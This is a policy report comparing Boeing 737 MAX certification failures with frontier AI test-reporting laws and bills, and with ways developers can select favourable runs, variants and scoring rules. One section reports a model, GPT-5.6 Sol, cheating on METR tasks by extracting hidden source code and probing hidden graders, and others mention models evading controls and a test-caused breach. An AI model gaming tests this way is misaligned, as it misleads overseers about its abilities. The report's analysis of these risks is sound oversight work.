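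Boeing also counted on pilots to correct a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. If the pilot took eight seconds, it would move twice as far. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the figure, and cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected.

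MCAS could activate repeatedly if the sensor reading stayed wrong. Boeing concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. But if the crew brought it only part of the way back, the next activation would start with the stabiliser already out of position. Other warnings set off by the same faulty sensor could also distract the crew. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots respond to a false sensor reading came from earlier aircraft, and Boeing did not validate them with MCAS installed.

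One of the flight tests had a similar weakness. To check that pilots could control the aircraft with the stabiliser in the wrong position, Boeing assumed it would move for three seconds at 0.2 degrees a second, the speed of the ordinary electric control, for a total of 0.6 degrees. At the faster MCAS speed, it would have moved 0.81 degrees, about a third more. The aircraft therefore passed a test that did not represent what MCAS could do.

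Boeing's probability calculation is also questionable. Boeing needed the hazardous MCAS failure to have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million (10^-7). It multiplied the chance of the system failing by 10^-3, its estimate of how often the aircraft would be in certain parts of its flight range. With that factor, the system could fail once in 10,000 times (10^-4) and still meet the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed the factor was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculating the risk of a failure. The factor is especially hard to justify for a system that a faulty sensor can activate in ordinary flight.

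### What FAA staff were told

Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS in briefings, but the information reached separate groups in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see what the whole system could do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's formal filings would not have shown FAA engineers how MCAS was built, which sensors it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Several of the documents were revisions of filings for the older 737, and Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the low-speed function.

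Boeing gave the FAA only a summary of its hazard assessment and left important assumptions about pilots in internal documents. The summary arrived when the FAA was about to authorise its own flight tests, too late for the agency to influence the design. Boeing also did not share its analysis of combined failures, although Europe's aviation regulator had recommended including it in the formal filings.

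Another part of the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, looks at how crews will operate a new aircraft and what training they will need. During certification, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual. As a result, the FAA board responsible for pilot training did not fully understand the function and could not judge what pilots needed to learn about it. Airline pilots would have had little chance of recognising a malfunction in a system that the manual did not describe.

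In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud this second group, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, according to the department's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021). JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing* (2021) reports the allegation that Boeing failed to tell the group essential details of how MCAS worked and left them out of manuals and training materials. Boeing admitted in court documents that it had deceived the FAA.

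The deception explains only part of what the FAA missed. The charge concerned the people who assessed pilot training, while many of the shortcomings the technical reviewers found were in the filings for certification engineers. Those engineers could have failed to understand MCAS clearly even if nobody had lied, because Boeing had spread its description across several documents and had not kept all of it up to date.

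### Whether the aircraft complied

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that had grown too close to the company. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the report also blamed pressure to keep up production and a culture of concealment. The report describes a test scenario in which a Boeing pilot took about 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, far longer than the four seconds assumed. The pilot found the result "catastrophic".

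Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that the regulations were at fault if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less sure that the aircraft had complied. It agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but asked the FAA to recheck the aircraft against three other rules, including the one on stall tests. Boeing had never assessed MCAS against the rule on cockpit equipment.

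The FAA had expert staff and a very large volume of documents, but much of the safety evidence described an earlier version of MCAS or an earlier aircraft. Each reused analysis may have been sound when Boeing first wrote it. A conformity inspection would not necessarily have revealed the problem, because inspectors compare the aircraft with its current drawings and do not check whether the safety assessment matches those drawings.

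### Reform since the crashes

Within nine days of the first crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots, but it let the MAX keep flying. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. The first two safety issues in the FAA's review of the aircraft were the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor and the repeated MCAS commands (FAA, 2021). Fortune (2024) reports that Boeing made MCAS less powerful and connected it to two sensors.

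The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how that system can fail. This requirement would have covered MCAS. Before the FAA delegates a finding on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how people will respond. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer employee who makes findings on its behalf, and the act forbids companies to interfere with these employees' work. The act makes them easier to supervise, but they are not independent because they still work for the manufacturer.

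The act also called for safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks across a company. The FAA amended Part 21 in April 2024 to require them for most aircraft manufacturers. The FAA also took back Boeing's power to issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019, and returned part of that power in September 2025.

Boeing never stood trial on the fraud charge. Less than a tenth of its 2021 settlement of about $2.5 billion was a criminal penalty, according to a breakdown by the news service PubKGroup, and the rest was compensation for airlines and the victims' families. Prosecutors said in May 2024 that Boeing had violated the agreement, but a year later they agreed to drop the charge in return for more than $1.1 billion in payments and investment (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge dismissed the case that November.

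Congress also told the FAA to re-examine how it approves changed designs. In June 2026, Part 21 in the eCFR still allowed a manufacturer to rely on older rules for any part of an aircraft that the FAA finds unaffected by a change. Under Part 21, a change is significant if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. That safeguard works only if someone rechecks the assumptions when the design changes. When Boeing added MCAS to the MAX, it kept its old assumptions about pilots, and the FAA did not require Boeing to test them. The same problem arises when developers alter AI models after testing.

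## What AI laws and bills require developers to report

Frontier AI developers have far fewer duties to report test results than drug or aircraft makers do, and the duties they have are all recent. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. The European Union asks for more detail than California does, in its code of practice for complying with the AI Act. By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills, but Congress had not passed a comparable law.

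### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every covered company must publish a report when it releases a new model. A smaller company only has to give basic facts, such as the model's release date, the languages it handles and its intended uses. A large company must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the part that external evaluators played, and any other steps it took under its safety framework. A smaller company could therefore train a very capable model without having to publish any test results.

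The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human hacker plan an attack, while the hacker directs every step, does not clearly fit any of these conditions.

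The act requires summaries but does not specify what they must contain. The hypothetical developer's sentence about its 40% score on hacking tasks would probably meet the requirement, even though it leaves out how the company ran the test.

SB 53 also does not prescribe any tests or thresholds. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, outside testing and the security of unreleased models. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore loosen a threshold shortly before a release and tell the public afterwards. The act does not require developers to keep old frameworks online, whereas ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every earlier version of a trial's entry.

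Developers often continue to train a model after releasing it, so the safety evidence can describe an earlier version, as happened with Boeing's MCAS. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but doesn't define the phrase. Each large developer sets out in its framework how it will decide whether a change qualifies. If a developer trained a released model for another month on programming tasks, the developer's own criteria would determine whether it had to report the new model's hacking ability.

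#### What the state receives and what companies can withhold

Developers may use a powerful model internally long before they release it. They must send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from this internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The office must limit access to the summaries to staff who need them.

A developer can redact trade secrets from its public documents, along with anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information, and keep the original for five years. It does not have to send the original to the state, so an official who doubts a redaction at first has only the public version.

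The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A court might find a true score from a weak test misleading if the developer knew that an ordinary improvement to the test would have doubled the score, but proving that the developer knew would require internal records.

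#### Checks and penalties

No state office is required to check the test results that developers publish. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports of serious incidents, but not system cards. The act does not require an independent audit either. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved with each model, but it can report no involvement.

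The state may therefore depend on employees to tell it when a report is misleading. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise such concerns internally. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that speaking up contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

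Only the attorney general can seek a fine, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish the basic facts about its model would break the act but would not face a fine under that section.

### New York, Illinois and a failed bill in Utah

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's SB 53, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the testing nonprofit METR for AI company staff. RAISE requires more detailed safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

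Illinois goes further than California by requiring independent audits. But until the audits begin in 2028, readers of model reports in the United States will mostly depend on whatever outside checks the developer chose to arrange.

CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Utah's HB 286 is an exception because it failed despite being close to California's law. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and would have added a child protection plan for popular chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill failed in the Senate.

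### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places safety duties on companies that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model available in the EU, unless the European Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. This threshold is a tenth of California's and applies regardless of the company's revenue. Companies can meet these duties by following the Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show that it complies by other adequate means. According to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, companies in Meta's position can expect more requests for information and access.

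Signatories must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. California's SB 53 does not list manipulation, and its category of attacks without human oversight is narrower than cyber offence.

#### What the AI Office receives

Measure 7.3 of the Code requires a signatory to include all relevant evaluation results in its model report, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. In a hacking test, these would be tasks and the model's attempts to complete them. The samples can reveal problems that aren't visible in a score, such as a model scoring low partly because it refused many of the tasks. Five random samples have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of including at least one refusal if the model refused half the tasks, but about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) if it refused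 one in 20.

Five samples are enough to reveal a common fault but not a rare one, and far too few to recalculate the score. The AI Office also has to trust that the developer chose them at random. But the samples still show a regulator what the model did, which a California summary doesn't have to disclose.

Under Measure 7.7, the signatory must give the AI Office the report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. It can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The public gets less information than the regulator, much as with drug trials. Measure 10.2 calls for a shorter public summary where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and the signatory can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

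#### Rules for the tests themselves

The Code also sets conditions for testing, which SB 53 does not. Kodama and Chen list what evaluators should have under the Code where appropriate, including a version of the model with minimal safeguards, information about its training and earlier results, enough computing power and staff, and enough time (the Code recommends at least 20 business days). Access to a version with few safeguards makes it harder for a developer to count the model's refusals as inability. But words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" are vague enough that people can dispute whether a particular test was good enough.

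A signatory should also have independent external evaluators test each new model, with similar resources. It can skip both this testing and the published summary report for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already had a full assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on a set of light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to raise the risk.

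This exemption spares a company from repeating months of work for a minor update. But whether outsiders run thorough tests can then depend on the developer's own quick ones. If weak elicitation misses an improvement in hacking ability, the model may look no more dangerous than its predecessor and be exempted from the tests most likely to reveal the mistake. Under its Changed Product Rule, the FAA relied on Boeing's judgement in the same way.

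Although the Code contains no fines, the AI Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

### Enforcement so far

The best-known allegation under SB 53 is the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI released models without the risk tiers that its framework promised. If the complaint is correct, OpenAI may have broken both its duty to follow its own framework and its duty to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under that framework. OpenAI might answer that the evaluations it published were sufficient summaries. No court has settled how closely a developer must follow the wording of its framework. The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI may not settle that question either, because the suit concerns how the company ran its tests.

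In Europe, signatories have been expected to follow the Code since August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying duties began in August 2026. The Commission can ask a company for documents and information before deciding whether to seek a fine. Because companies file their full reports in confidence, outsiders would struggle to identify a poor one. The Midas Project, by contrast, could make its complaint because OpenAI had to publish both its framework and its results.

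### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft closely followed the state laws on frameworks and reports.

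The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations but divides developers into three tiers. Over the past three years, a large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A start-up that earned $40 million a year and spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would be large under this bill but not in California, because its revenue is below $500 million.

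Every covered developer would have to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report would include any risk assessments the developer made under a framework, and their results. The information would have to be machine-readable, so that researchers could compare models without copying figures from long documents by hand. A developer could redact sensitive material, but would have to send the complete version to the Commerce Department. The department would decide what counts as a substantial modification, which SB 53 leaves to developers.

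That power may be narrower than it looks. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). More training could make a model better at hacking without changing how the developer deploys it. The developer might then not have to report again unless the department treated the result as a new model.

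The bill is also weaker than SB 53 on false statements. It prohibits only inaccuracies or false impressions that developers knowingly create in these reports, so a careless company could publish a badly wrong result without breaking that rule.

#### Compliance audits and licensed verifiers

Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that these auditors would not closely evaluate the merits of a framework. A developer could therefore pass the audit by faithfully applying a weak threshold.

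Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the department and the company at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to give its opinion of that plan. If the company had materially limited the verifier's access, the verifier would have to say so in its report.

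These verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's delegated staff. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and a verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The bill counters this by letting the department revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected. The bill also shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection may persuade more firms to become verifiers, but it also removes one of their reasons to be careful.

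The bill would require verifiers to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it does not explain how to measure either. Two honest verifiers could see the same hacking test results and reach different decisions because only one expected the model to speed up medical research.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Ordinary violations of the reporting rules would cost up to $1 million a day, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. The US attorney general could sue, as could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports.

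| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Over 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who reports test results | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Signatories with a covered model | Developers that assess risk under a framework |
| Deadline | By release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | By release, with a delay for confidential releases |
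| Recipient | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public; the Commerce Department also gets redacted text |
| Detail | Summaries | All relevant results and at least five random samples per evaluation | Assessments and results, in machine-readable form |
| Outside check | None required | External evaluators, with exemptions | Annual audits for large developers; licensed verifiers for very large ones |
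| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | $1 million per violation per day |

### Reporting incidents during tests

A test can cause harm, as an OpenAI test did in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. The laws and bills differ on whether a company would have to report such an incident.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above the act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach does not seem to meet any of these criteria. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around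 controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test prompted its models to look for ways to break into systems, which is not quite the same as provoking deception, so lawyers could argue for or against applying the exception.

The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury requirement. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. The breach would probably qualify, although the bill does not define loss of control.

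Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But it covers only systems that developers offer to others, and only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

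The EU Code sets its deadlines by type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report that includes the root cause within 60 days after that. These follow-ups can help a regulator judge whether an earlier safety test should have predicted the problem. California lets a company amend its first report but does not require it to.

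### Government reviews and voluntary promises

Unlike the reporting laws, the American AI Security Act, a bill from November 2026, would require the National Security Agency to review models before release. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the agency the model itself, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or weapons programmes. It would not have to rely on the developer's account of its own tests, but it would need enough skilled staff to finish on time.

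The White House has preferred voluntary measures. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump calls this approach "self-policing". A company that ignored the accord might be embarrassed but would not face the fines that apply under SB 53.

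Government practice may be stricter than the voluntary policy suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, some developers already need something close to government approval, but there are no published rules on which test results are acceptable. ARI wants Congress to pass a law, so it has an interest in stressing this point.

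OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026, and ARI counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that have published blueprints for a federal law. A single law would save developers from filing different reports in different states, and it could replace state requirements that they find harder to meet.

### Federal law and the states

Congress has to decide whether a federal law would replace the state laws or add to them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave in place state rules that protect children. Duties in those three areas are the core of SB 53, which says it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

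On November 19, 2026, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. States could keep stricter rules, such as a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. She had not released the bill text by November 26, when Broadband Breakfast reported on the outline. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, said he was drafting a testing, auditing and disclosure bill that would also override only weaker state laws.

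In September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported almost no chance of a law before the midterm elections. Democrats then won both chambers and will hold 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a new law would probably need Republican support, plus Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports bipartisan interest in frontier model safety but describes the timing and scope of any law as uncertain.

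Lieu hoped to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ended. Any bill that fails to pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. As of December 4, AP reported no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

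## Choosing which tests, runs and versions to report

A large developer in California must summarise its safety test results, but the law does not require it to list every test it ran. The developer can therefore make a dangerous model look safer without inventing any data. It can repeat a test and report only the best run, or test several variants of a model and report only the best one. It can also choose a scoring rule after seeing the results, or test a version that differs from the one it releases. As with outcome switching in drug trials, readers cannot see the results the developer left out.

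### The best of several runs

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 15% of the tasks in a hacking test. Its new model has a true success rate of 20%, so it should get the safeguards. The test has 40 tasks, and the model falls below the threshold if it solves five or fewer.

If each task is an independent trial, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k successes in n tasks:

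P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here n is 40 and p is 0.2. Summing over k from 0 to 5 gives about 0.16. A single test therefore has about a 16% chance of wrongly clearing the model, even if the developer does nothing improper.

Suppose the developer runs ten such tests, each with 40 fresh tasks. The chance that all ten reach the threshold is (1 − 0.161)^10, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one falls below it is about 83%. The developer can publish a test that falls below the threshold and call the other nine practice runs.

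| Tests run | Chance that at least one score is below 15% | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 20% |
| 3 | 41% | 15% |
| 5 | 59% | 13% |
| 10 | 83% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 9% |

Selecting the highest or lowest of several scores moves the result by an amount that depends on how many scores there are and how much they vary. If N independent scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected highest score is μ + c × σ and the expected lowest is μ − c × σ. The multiplier c depends only on N. It is 0.56 for two scores, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. For large N it grows very slowly, roughly like √(2 ln N), so the first few hidden runs cause most of the distortion. In the hacking test, σ is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 40), or 6.3 percentage points. The expected lowest of ten scores is therefore about 10%, close to the exact 11% in the table and roughly half the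 model's true rate.

The calculation assumes fresh tasks each time. If the developer reruns the same 40 tasks, and the model always solves the same eight and fails the other 32, every run scores 20% and the developer gains nothing by choosing among them. If success on each attempt is purely a matter of chance, reruns vary as much as fresh tests do. Most models probably fall in between. Larger tests also leave less room for selection. With 400 tasks, the chance of a score below 15% is about 0.4% for one test and 4% for the lowest of ten.

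### The best of several variants

Developers often finish training with several versions of a model that differ only in the last stages. It makes sense to test them all and release the best, but the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the test adds random error of the same size. On average, the top score will be about 11 points above the variants' mean. Half of that lead comes from the random error and would disappear in a new test.

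The best-documented case involves a test of general ability, on which developers want high scores. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants without having to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 variants between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten in the same period, and academic labs tested none.

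Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much a company could gain this way, but their figures conflict. They give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, although more variants should produce a larger gain. On the site's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

They also ran a small experiment on the site itself. Two identical copies of a model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

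The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They objected that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. They put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. They added that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and that any company could test private variants under rules that had been public since March 2024. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation confused picking a better variant, which a benchmark is supposed to help with, with picking a lucky one.

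LMArena's estimate is plausible for a site that collects thousands of votes per variant. Dividing 11 points by 2.25, the multiplier for fifty scores, gives a standard error of about 5 points. But the identical copies had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points on average. The gain therefore depends heavily on how many votes come in before the company chooses. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.

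Fresh votes do not reveal the unpublished scores. LMArena initially defended itself by saying that it published only the score of the model a company released. The software developer Simon Willison replied that letting companies hide their other scores encouraged them to game the system and concealed useful information about how well they build models.

The site, now called Arena, has since tightened some of its rules. As of April 2026, it marks a score from pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. Companies also cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun. But they can still test several unreleased variants, withdraw them and receive the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time.

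### The most favourable scoring rule

A developer that reports every run can still choose how to count the results. METR (2026) faced this choice in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that graded its work. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three different rules for counting the attempts in which it cheated.

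| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

The same set of runs produced all of these estimates, and the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task properly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

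METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. But because METR published all three figures and identified its standard rule, readers could see how much the result depended on the choice of rule. A developer could have published only the 11-hour figure to play down the model's abilities, or only the 270-hour figure to impress customers.

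Scoring is one of many choices that can change a test's result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 ways of testing whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate. The versions differed in the model, the prompts, the questions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that all showed the effect and present it as consistent. Although anchoring is not a dangerous ability, developers make similar choices about prompts, retries and refusals when they test for dangerous abilities.

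Readers can rarely check these choices. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. These gaps would make selective reporting hard to spot, but they don't prove it, because honest testers also use different settings.

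### Testing one version and releasing another

SB 53 has no equivalent of aviation's conformity inspection, which checks that the item tested matches the design submitted for approval. A developer could therefore test an early checkpoint of a model and publish those results when it releases a later, more capable checkpoint.

In April 2025, Chatbot Arena ranked a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, while the public received a different version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena, which runs the ranking, said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and promised to rank the public version too. LMArena now requires companies that want a model ranked before its general release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they intend to release. If LMArena finds a difference, it removes the model until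 it can test the public version.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) tried to match the safety reports of nine companies to the models those companies were serving to customers. None of the companies published enough for an outsider to confirm a match. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report does not specify which dated version produced the results.

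Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could also use. Even so, some of its dangerous-capability results were the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is cautious, because it is more likely to overstate the released model's danger than to understate it. But readers cannot tell how the released model itself scored.

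The model is also only part of what customers use. Companies add system prompts (standing instructions to the model), filters that block harmful content, and software that decides which model answers a request. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own service does not use. The results of a safeguard test on one service may therefore not apply to the other, even if the model is identical.

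#### Changes after release

A model can also change after its release while keeping the same name. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten releases in 19 months. DeepSeek recorded those changes in its public release notes, but not every company publishes such a record.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to look for undisclosed changes to a model. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some services let customers see these probabilities. The researchers sent the letter "x" to a service every hour, asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities from one 24-hour period with those from the next. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training.

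The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and none on the 19 that belonged to OpenAI. All but three of the changes affected models that many companies host and whose weights anyone can download. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two refused to share details.

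The 37 changes may not all be changes to the model, because the method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. It also works only on services that reveal the model's output probabilities, which were about 23% of those the researchers could reach on one large platform. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a newer method that needs only the model's ordinary answers, and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints.

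### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

A developer that dislikes a test result can change the threshold in its safety framework instead of the test. Outsiders can object only if they notice the revision.

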